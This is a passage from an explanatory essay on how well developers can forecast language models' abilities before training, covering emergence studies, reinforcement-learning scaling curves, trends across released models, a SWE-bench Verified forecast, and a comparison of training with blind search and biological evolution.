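*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) deals with this using a method called PassUntil, which generates answers to a problem until one or two are correct or it reaches a set maximum, such as 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 5,000, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 5,000. A single estimate like this is very rough, but averaging over many problems gives a more reliable one.

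The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The smallest had pass rates of around 1 in 100,000, but these rates rose steadily with size and approximately followed the formula

pass rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 has the same shape, with compute in place of size. From the smaller models, the researchers predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's programming score with a deviation of only 0.05 percent.

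That forecast is only modestly impressive, because the series also includes a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers increased data in proportion to model size, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the 1.5-billion-parameter one. More importantly, small models improved measurably on tasks where an ordinary test would have shown no improvement.

The method works only on tasks where a random guess would almost never be right. A rise in pass rate from 0 to 0.1 percent is a sign of a new ability, but on a four-option test a rise from 25 to 25.1 percent could easily be luck. To avoid a similar problem, the researchers removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, from a task of guessing films from emoji.

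Even with fine measurement, performance on some tasks improved faster and faster as models grew, so a forecast based on the formula would be too low. Hu, Liu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They hypothesize that a model may contain several competing mechanisms for the same task, and that better ones take over as the model grows.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied how far such trends extend. They gave models from the Pythia series up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school mathematics problems and recorded how many problems the models solved at least once. They then used results from smaller and partly trained models to predict the largest model's result.

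When the score allowed one attempt or 100, forecasts from compute became reliable only if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When it allowed 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. In the first two cases, the error levelled off at about 10 percent of the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 10 percent, the forecast would be about 8 or 13 percent. These results come from one family of models with at most 12 billion parameters, but they suggest that repeated sampling doesn't make very long extrapolations reliable.

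### Chance differences between runs

Developers usually train only one model at each size, but training depends partly on chance. A number called the random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that among many models that differed only in this number, some acquired an ability while others didn't.

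In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two distinct groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

A developer who trains one model per size would not see this gradual change. Suppose 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 70 percent at the next larger size. With one run at each, the developer has a 49 percent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden gain. The chance of two failures is 21 percent, as is the chance of two successes, and there is a 9 percent chance that the larger model fails where the smaller one succeeded. A temporary decline like the one on Hindsight Neglect could arise in a similar way, though no one can tell from OpenAI's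 single run per model whether it did.

The researchers also tried this with real language models. Training dozens of them from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took already trained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the parameters of the top layer with random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. Models in one group scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while those in the other scored 25 percent or more. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25 percent or above. The split among the smaller models remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused it.

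Training loss, by contrast, varied only slightly across the 80 runs and formed a single cluster. A developer could therefore have forecast every run's training loss correctly without knowing which models would be able to take the test.

It is unclear how much this matters for the largest models, since nobody can afford to train one 80 times. The split on MMLU was also mainly about the answer format, which developers can teach in post-training. But larger models are not always more consistent. On a test of English grammar, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent, while six-layer models scored either 100 percent or, less often, 0 percent, depending on which of two rules they had learned.

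In the addition experiment, a few models began to succeed at sizes well below the one at which most did. Training many tiny models could therefore help forecasters spot an ability that they would miss with a single run at each size.

### A smooth total made of sudden gains

Amodei's comparison of loss with average weather had already appeared in his paper with Ganguli and colleagues. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, 2023) turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a network's knowledge consists of many small skills, each of which the network either has or lacks, and it learns them starting with those that are useful most often.

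An invented example shows how sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose half of all tokens require the first skill, a sixth require the second, a twelfth require the third, and so on, with a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) for skill number k. Suppose also that lacking a skill adds 1 to the loss on every token that requires it. The reducible loss of a model with n skills is then

1/(n + 1)

This is 0.1 for a model with 9 skills, 0.01 for one with 99 and 0.001 for one with 999. The curve is smooth and follows a simple scaling law, even though the model acquires each skill all at once.

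Learning the hundredth skill lowers the loss by only about 0.0001. Marin's Delphi forecast had an error of 0.2 percent, which at a loss of 2 would be 0.004, or 40 times as much. A developer therefore can't tell from even an excellent forecast of total loss whether the model will have a particular rare skill.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo note that this account depends on strong assumptions about the data. The total loss would also be smooth if every skill improved gradually, so its smoothness is not evidence for the account. Results for single tasks are mixed. GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually when the researchers scored it with partial credit, while Zhao and colleagues' models tended either to learn a task or to fail at it.

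If the account is right, developers could in principle predict the order in which skills appear by counting how often each one is useful in the training text. That may be feasible for a skill as simple as adding two numbers. But finding a flaw in software probably combines many skills, and nobody has a list of them.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Loss and ability are more closely connected when the training data stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang found that models trained on the same data do about equally well on benchmarks if they reach the same loss. This holds even if one model is small and trained for a long time and the other is large and trained briefly.

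Wei and colleagues had already suggested plotting abilities against loss. They compared the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla with their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia text. They warned that such comparisons become difficult when models have different training data, and Lourie, Hu and Cho later confirmed this.

This finding makes two-step forecasts like those for the OLMo models reasonable. But a developer can look up the score for a given loss only if some earlier model has reached that loss.

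Suppose a developer's small models reach losses between 2.6 and 2.0, and the developer correctly forecasts a loss of 1.7 for the large one. The developer knows what models can do at 2.0, but no model trained on this data has reached 1.7. Under the rule, two models at 1.7 would have similar abilities, but the developer can't use the rule to work out what those abilities are. To predict them, the developer still has to extend the curve of score against loss, and any of the problems described above can make that extension wrong.

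The curve may also have a sharp bend. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite Du and colleagues as claiming that abilities become predictable only after the loss falls below a certain threshold. The small models in this example will all score at chance whether the threshold for a task is 1.9, which the large model's loss will fall below, or 1.5, which it won't. The developer can't tell from their scores which threshold applies.

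The rule that equal loss means equal ability may also fail for individual models near a threshold. Zhao and colleagues' partly retrained models had the same data and nearly the same training loss, but only some could answer MMLU questions. Models with equal loss could still have equal ability on average, but a developer that trains one large model needs to know what that particular model can do.

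### What better measurement could fix

Better measurement helps most when small models already have a weak form of an ability. Partial credit and repeated sampling can then show progress that an ordinary test would miss, and recording the probability of every option can show how close a model is to changing its answer. One audit found clean trends on only 39 percent of tasks, and these methods alone may be enough to make some of the others predictable.

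Wei and colleagues found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks with emergent abilities improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance, but they still couldn't use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Hu, Liu and colleagues raise a related problem with smooth measures. People who want a working program care about whether it runs, so a forecaster who switches to a smoother measure has to convert the result back into the score people care about.

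Measurement also can't remove chance from a single training run. At best, a developer could use many small runs to estimate that a large model has, for example, a 60 percent chance of acquiring an ability. That estimate would be useful for planning safeguards, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the finished model would have the ability.

Some techniques are useful only for large models, so tests on small ones can be misleading. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In the experiments Wei and colleagues reviewed, this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with 68 billion. A developer who had tried this fine-tuning only on small models would have had good reason to abandon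 it. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so even a correct forecast of this threshold would quickly have become outdated.

Finally, a developer can't forecast a score on a test that nobody has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues argue that developers may not know about most of a model's abilities even after training it, because an ability can stay hidden until someone enters the right prompt. They give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could prompt it to discuss any topic.

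## Forecasts for models after reinforcement learning and tool use

Most published forecasts concern pre-trained models, but customers use models that have also been through reinforcement learning and can reason at length and use tools. This difference matters more now, at least in some subjects, than it did for GPT-4, whose pre-trained and finished versions did equally well on exam questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared pre-trained models with the best finished models built on the same amount of pre-training compute. The pre-trained models were close to the best finished ones on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions.

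Developers have also put much more compute into reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A tenfold increase from DeepSeek's level would bring reinforcement learning to more than a third of pre-training compute.

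Tools can change a score just as much. A model works on a software task through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and edit files. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold fixed about 33 percent of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2 percent. A forecast of the model's loss could not have predicted this difference.

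### Forecasting a run from its first half

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 of them back for testing. Every 100 steps, they had the model attempt each test problem 16 times and recorded the average pass rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

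R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the pass rate at that compute. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

As an invented example, suppose a model's pass rate starts at 30 percent, has a ceiling of 65 percent and reaches the midpoint between them after 4,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1.7. The pass rate is 33 percent after 1,000 hours, 47.5 percent after 4,000 and 62 percent after 16,000. Between 50,000 and 100,000 hours, it rises by less than half a percentage point.

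The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Using data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5 percent. The 1-point difference is within the noise, since the estimated ceilings of three runs with identical settings varied by up to 1.5 points. The researchers also say that pass rates in the second half of the run closely followed the forecast.

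This is a good result, but the extrapolation factor is only 2. A forecaster who assumed no improvement after the halfway point would have been wrong by less than half a point if the real run was as far along its curve by then as the invented one, and by about 9 points if it had made only half of its eventual gain. The real run levelled off near 65 percent, so it was probably closer to the first case, which is easier to forecast.

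The choice of formula mattered more than the amount of data. Pre-training scaling laws for a rising score usually have the form A − D/C^B. This formula gave a ceiling of 100 percent when fitted to the same half of the run. It gave 74 percent when Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 hours, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5 percent. The outcome of this run is one of their reasons for preferring the S-shaped curve. A developer working on a new kind of task would have to choose a formula without knowing the outcome of such a run.

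#### How much of the run the forecast needs

Khatri and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the first half of a run and predicted the second half. For Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 series, they fitted it to the first 16,000 of 45,000 GPU-hours, just over a third. They usually ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the pass rate rises quickly at the start before settling onto the curve.

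The method also requires a training recipe that stays stable. The researchers' original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. Its curve up to that point would have been a poor guide to a longer run. They eventually developed a recipe they call ScaleRL, and the experiments behind it took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total.

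In one experiment, a small technical change, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. One program generates the model's answers and another adjusts its parameters, and rounding makes the two calculate slightly different probabilities. The more precise arithmetic reduces this mismatch. A forecast made before this fix was found would have been about 9 points too low, even with the same model and training problems.

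The curves also help developers choose between methods, because the best method early in a run is often not the best later. Khatri and colleagues found that smaller batches gave better results at first but led to a lower ceiling. They also found that allowing longer answers raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) uses similar curves to decide how many times a model should attempt each problem during training. The best number rises with compute and then levels off, and it is smaller for harder problems.

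### Forecasting before the run starts

A developer can learn from the first half of a training run how good the model was to begin with, how quickly it learns and whether the training software works. Without this information, the developer has to infer all three from other models. Khatri and colleagues left the question of how results depend on model size and pre-training to later research, and several groups have since studied parts of it.

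Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, extrapolated from smaller models to a larger one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the share of wrong answers, L, approximately followed

log L = −k log C + E

where k is how quickly the model learns and E depends on how good it was to begin with. With an invented k of 0.1, ten times more compute would reduce the share of wrong answers from 50 to about 40 percent. Larger models learn faster, but the advantage shrinks with size. Using models of up to 32 billion parameters, the researchers predicted k for the 72-billion-parameter model, and they say the prediction closely matched the result.

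This forecast is for a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, although the model is only 2.25 times larger than the largest one in the fit. To turn k into a score, a developer also needs the starting level, which it can measure after pre-training. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models well, but they reached lower scores. The largest peaked at about 50 percent, compared with about 59 percent for the largest Qwen model, so a developer can't apply the constants from one series to another.

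#### From pre-training loss to the finished model

A developer that wants to forecast the finished model before pre-training has to connect the two phases. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with small models that play chess, because training many language models through both phases would have cost too much. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Their formula is

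score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

Here, f(L) is the score that a model with pre-training loss L reaches after a fixed amount C_ref of reinforcement learning. The second term adds the effect of using more or less than C_ref. The gain g from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning depends on the model's size N and especially on the number of pre-training tokens T.

Models with lower pre-training loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. The correlation between the ranking by loss and the ranking by score was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. Loss predicted scores after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores just before reinforcement learning began. If this also holds for large language models, forecasts of loss will remain useful even though the pre-trained model is no longer the final product.

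A correlation between rankings shows only that the order is right, and the scores could still be several points off. Shen and colleagues checked their formula by leaving out one run at a time, but they gave it the model's actual pre-training loss, which a developer forecasting before pre-training would also have to predict. They found a similar pattern across 14 pre-training checkpoints of a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics. All 14 came from one recipe, so this doesn't show that loss can be compared across recipes.

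#### A longer extrapolation in games

The longest extrapolation comes from programs that learn to play video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small runs to predict the best training settings, the best model size and the final performance of larger runs. They tested these predictions in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, using 10 times more compute. In Craftax, the predicted settings gave an average score of 63.46, compared with 64.76 for the best settings they found by searching. They then trained an agent with 100 times more compute and set a record for the game.

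The researchers' forecasts of performance worked only after they changed how they measured it. A game's points don't rise smoothly as a player improves, so they used Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often one player beats another. They counted a win whenever one agent scored more than another on the same level. In Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means the better agent wins on about 80 percent of levels.

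A developer who needs to predict an agent's score would still have to convert the rating back into points, as with other smooth measures. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that scaling laws exist for every task. In Craftax, the best model size briefly fell as compute increased, which no simple formula for model size would have predicted. Their agents learn from scratch in a single game, so it is unclear how much of this applies to language models.

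### Tasks unlike the training problems

Khatri and colleagues predicted pass rates on problems of the same kind as those in training, but customers will give a model many other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such forecasts also work on other kinds of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued both runs to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute.

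The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less so for programming and planning. The researchers compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the pattern Meta reported for Muse Spark. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so a forecaster at that point could not have used the quality of the fit to choose between them. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

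Training on mathematics can also affect other abilities in unexpected ways. Cheng and colleagues used the same problems to train a model from Google's Gemma 3 series, and its scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's on many tasks outside mathematics. Tan and colleagues found that their models improved on new mathematics tests but hardly at all in programming and science, and that the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. A developer can therefore forecast a mathematics score correctly without knowing whether the model has improved at other tasks.

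### Trends across released models

Researchers can look for trends in the scores of models others have released instead of training their own. This costs very little and covers finished products. But the models differ in data, architecture and training methods, so the same amount of compute doesn't always produce the same ability.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) related compute to a few measures of general ability, and those measures to the score they wanted to predict. They collected benchmark scores for 77 pre-trained models from 21 series and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted average of the scores that best captures the differences between models, then a second one that best captures the remaining differences, and so on.

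The first average, which the researchers interpret as general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly to programming. The three together accounted for about 97 percent. Within each series, all three rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then used an S-shaped curve to convert them into a score on a harder task. The two-step forecasts for the OLMo models were similar, but used loss instead of general ability.

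The approach assumes that model series differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into these abilities. If so, a developer can test a few small models from a new series to measure its efficiency, then use results from other developers' models to predict how the series will perform on a harder task. Ruan and colleagues report that they predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from weaker models, and some supposedly emergent abilities from models smaller than Llama 2 7B. They also registered their fitted formulas so that others could check them against later models.

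If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the average by 20 points, explaining 97 percent of the variation still leaves typical errors of about 3.5 points. With general ability alone, they would be about 9 points. Errors of this size are small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but often too large to compare two leading models.

#### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang and colleagues estimated the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and the best available post-training. They used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 of their own. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of finished models with a given amount of pre-training compute should score below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives a score of 54 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and 42 percent on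 GPQA.

One study used models from one period to fit a line meant to lie above 98 percent of models' scores at a given amount of compute, then checked it against models from the next period. The share of new models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of 98 percent on four benchmarks, which test general reasoning, multi-step reasoning, graduate-level science and broad knowledge. On mathematics, newer models exceeded the line more often than intended because developers kept finding ways to get better results from the same compute. Instruction following showed a weaker version of the same problem.

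A coverage error of 2 percent is a less strict test than it seems, because a line far above every model would also achieve it. If 1,000 new models come out, 20 should score above the line. An error of −2 percent means that 40 do, and +2 percent means that none do. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem with a second measure, based on how far scores are from the line, which also stayed stable on the four benchmarks. Across all six benchmarks, the average coverage error was 2.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for a flat line that ignored compute.

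The researchers compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered. Their results show that a line can stay accurate for several months for models within that range, but they don't show that it would hold for a model larger than any used to fit it. The line also describes the best of many attempts, because developers can make many finished models from one pre-trained model. A developer training a single model will probably score below the line.

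### The forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well the best AI agents would do on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. They used models' release dates instead of training compute, which developers no longer published for most leading models.

They first tested six methods on 38 older models by predicting later models' scores from earlier ones. Predicting scores directly from compute gave a typical error of about 12 points. Predicting general ability from the release date, and then the score from general ability, reduced the error to about 8 points. For the forecast itself, they measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, because these were available for nearly all leading models. This version had a typical error of about 9.5 points.

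Surprisingly, a date predicts better than compute does. One likely reason is that the date also reflects improvements in data and methods, which usually arrive with more compute. Forecasting from dates therefore means assuming that the field will keep improving at about the same rate, without specifying how.

The researchers made two forecasts for January 2026 because scaffolds matter so much. They expected the best models to solve 54 percent of the problems with the researchers' own simple scaffold and 87 percent with the best scaffolds. (Their list of contributions gives 55 and 85 percent.) They warned that both figures might be too low, because they had fitted the trend mostly to models from before the rise of reasoning models such as o1.

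The higher forecast was about 4 to 6 points too high, a smaller error than the method's past record suggested. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was close to the best published result at the start of 2026. A forecaster who assumed no improvement on the 62.2 percent that Pimpale and colleagues cite would have been almost 19 points too low. Checking the lower forecast would require testing newer models with the same simple scaffold.

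In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

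These flaws make the forecast hard to judge. The audit's figures imply that about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, had faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would have scored about 84 percent, which is below the forecast of 87. Pimpale and colleagues' curve allowed scores up to 100 percent. But models that had seen problems in training would score higher than their ability justified. The forecast predicted the published score fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can predict how well models will repair software.

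The researchers were less certain about RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning. Their best guess was that AI agents would match the human experts' score around December 2026, but their 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a developer to plan its safeguards around.

### When the next model uses a new method

Developers can use trends across released models as a baseline. If a company extrapolates from small runs that its planned 10^24 FLOP model will score far below Zhang and colleagues' line in mathematics, other developers have probably found a better recipe. If small models trained with a new method score above the line for their compute, the method is worth testing at a larger scale.

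A developer cannot use the same trends to predict how much an untried method will add. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe could raise the best score at a given amount of compute, and that this would become visible when too many new models exceeded the old line, which can happen only after those models have been trained. A forecast from release dates allows for new methods on average, but a developer cannot use it to tell whether its own new method will succeed.

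Ruan and colleagues' approach can help if a new training method only makes training more efficient, because the developer can measure the gain on small models. It is less useful if the method improves some abilities much more than others. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, did far better than GPT-4.5 on the AIME mathematics contest but worse on multilingual questions and freelance programming jobs. A formula that converts general ability into a score would have had to rate o3-mini's general ability above GPT-4.5's for the mathematics contest and below it for the other tests. To forecast a model like this, a developer needs new small training runs that include the reinforcement learning it plans to use, with separate tests for each ability it cares about.

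## Whether this foresight resembles engineering or blind search

Developers' testing of new methods on small models looks like blind search, while their extrapolation to full scale looks more like engineering. Each term has its own literature, and the two overlap more than this contrast suggests.

### What makes a search blind

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought depends on blind variation and selective retention, as evolution does. Such a process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving the ones it selects. In evolution, these are mutation, survival and inheritance.

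A blind variation need not be random. McCarty (2003) notes in *the blind man's knowing* that "blind" refers to exploratory work done without adequate guidance. Someone who tries the keys on a ring in order is searching systematically, but still blindly if they have no idea which key fits.

A search can also be more or less blind. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes an idea by how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Meta knew a good deal beforehand about how well its chosen size for Llama 3 would work, because it had used small training runs to choose it. DeepSeek evidently knew less when it first stacked hyper-connections many layers deep and training became unstable.

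### How engineers know what will work

Engineering foresight is the ability to judge a design before building it, well enough to reject most alternatives and predict how the chosen one will perform. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, argued in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) that engineers acquire this ability partly through blind search.

One of his cases is the Davis wing. In the late 1930s, the inventor David Davis offered the aircraft maker Consolidated a wing shape derived by a method he did not fully explain. The wing did surprisingly well in a wind tunnel, and Consolidated used it on the B-24 bomber. The company's engineers had no good theory of why the wing worked, but they knew roughly how it would perform before they built the aircraft.

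The wind tunnel let Consolidated find its mistakes at less expense than building full aircraft. Vincenti, following Campbell, treats tests like this as vicarious trials, which take the place of building the real thing to see whether it works. A small training run likewise takes the place of a large one. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) also describes how research engineers use experiments to assess how well a theory will work as a design tool. A developer does something similar when it fits a scaling law to its smaller runs and checks whether the law predicts the largest run.

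*The Principle of Blind Variation* makes the stronger claim that all such guidance comes from earlier trial and error. On this view, scaling laws and a bridge-builder's knowledge are both products of blind search, so the claim doesn't show whether AI training is more like engineering or blind search. A more useful question is how much of the search a developer can finish before starting the expensive training run.

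### The argument from forecasts

The simplest case against calling training a blind search has two premises:

1. In a blind search, nobody can know the results before trying.
2. Developers know some of the results of a large training run before they start it.
3. Therefore, training a large model is not a blind search.

There is good evidence that developers can predict at least their models' loss before training. Marin, for example, registered a loss forecast for its largest Delphi run that was within 0.2 percent of the outcome.

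The claim about blind search is weaker because "results" is ambiguous. Someone might know how much a search will improve things overall without knowing which variations will cause the improvement or what new abilities will come with it. Evolution is a good test because its mutations are a standard example of blind variation.

### Predictable progress from blind mutations

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. As *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* explains, researchers move 1 percent of each population to fresh growth medium every day and store a sample every 500 generations. Each population doubles about 6.6 times a day to grow back a hundredfold, so 50,000 generations take about 21 years.

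To measure progress, the researchers mix equal amounts of evolved and ancestral bacteria and let them compete for a day. If the evolved bacteria double nine times while the ancestors double six, the evolved bacteria's relative fitness is 1.5.

In 2013, Wiser and colleagues compared two formulas for how fitness w changes with the number of generations t, as *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* recounts. One was a hyperbola, which levels off:

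w = 1 + at/(t + b)

The other was a power law, which rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit:

w = (bt + 1)^a

The constants a and b take different values in the two formulas. Both formulas fitted the measurements well, but the power law fitted much better. It also predicted later fitness accurately when the researchers fitted it only to early data, such as the first 20,000 generations.

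An invented example shows why the choice of formula matters. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, the power law gives a fitness of 1.27 after 2,000 generations, 1.59 after 20,000 and 1.74 after 50,000. A hyperbola that matches the values at 2,000 and 20,000 generations gives only 1.64 at 50,000, and it can never exceed 1.67. A forecaster who used the hyperbola would be assuming a limit that doesn't exist, which is the opposite of leaving a real limit, the irreducible loss, out of a scaling law.

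The extrapolation covered only 2.5 times as many generations as the data. In the invented example, someone who assumed no improvement after generation 20,000 would be about 9 percent too low. Marin's Delphi forecast was a much harder test, but the bacteria still show that the total effect of many blind steps can be predictable.

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes how this can happen. In roughly the first 2,000 generations, useful mutations had large effects, and the bacteria's fitness rose in steps. Progress then slowed, probably for two reasons. Bacteria with different useful mutations compete with each other, so some of those mutations are lost. A given mutation also helps a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. A simple model with these two effects produces a power law, even though it doesn't determine in advance which mutation comes next.

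#### The population that learned to use citrate

The growth medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as a carbon source when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations in this medium, only one of the 12 populations had evolved the ability to feed on citrate. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* calls the evolution of this ability a key discovery of the experiment.

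Lenski's team restarted the population from frozen samples. Bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never produced citrate users, but those from later generations were more likely to. An earlier mutation had apparently made the ability easier to evolve without providing it. Nobody could have seen this in the fitness curve, and even with a perfect forecast of average fitness, the researchers could not have predicted which population would evolve the ability, or when.

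The argument from forecasts therefore fails in its simple form. The bacteria's overall progress was predictable even though every mutation was blind, and one important ability came as a surprise. Language models are similar in that their loss falls smoothly while trends on individual tasks are uneven, as Hu and colleagues point out.

### What developers can do that evolution cannot

A better version of the argument is that developers use their forecasts to choose designs. The power law helped Lenski's colleagues understand the bacteria, but it had no effect on which mutations occurred. Natural selection can remove a mutation only after an organism has carried it, whereas a developer can reject a design for a large model without training it, as Meta did when it chose the size of Llama 3.

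When developers use forecasts to make choices such as model size, the amount of training text and the learning rate, those choices are much less blind than mutations, if they are blind at all. But a developer that makes these choices well may still have no idea which new abilities the model will have.

#### Pope's case against the comparison with evolution

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution for a different reason. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's capabilities could suddenly grow much faster, as humanity's did. People who expect this often point out that evolution took a very long time to produce humans, who then transformed the world very quickly.

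Pope thinks that humanity's takeoff had a cause that does not apply to AI. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. He assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, which adds up to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Evolution changes the genes once in that time. Humans keep some of this learning by passing it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

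AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their compute into one large run instead of millions of tiny ones and use small models to tune the training process. Pope cites OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 as an example. He doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run, so developers have no enormous amount of wasted learning that a small change could recover.

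OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this, but a large error would not undermine Pope's argument. Even if tuning had used ten times as much compute as the final run, the ratio would be nowhere near a billion. A more serious objection is that many animals also pass on information outside their genes, for example by teaching their young, so culture may not have been as sudden a break as Pope's account requires.

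In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Pope argues evolution supports no one's position, including his own. If Pope is right, people should stop citing human evolution as evidence of a coming jump in AI, but that would leave open whether developers can foresee what their models will do.

#### Gradient descent

Training also differs from evolution in how it makes each small change. In gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern training, a computer calculates for every parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. It then moves each one slightly in that direction.

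The formula C ≈ 6ND includes the compute for this calculation. Of the six operations per parameter per token, about two run the model and four calculate which direction to change each parameter. Gradient descent therefore finds all the directions with about twice the compute of running the model once, while a blind search that changed one parameter at a time would have to run a 70-billion-parameter model 70 billion times to find them.

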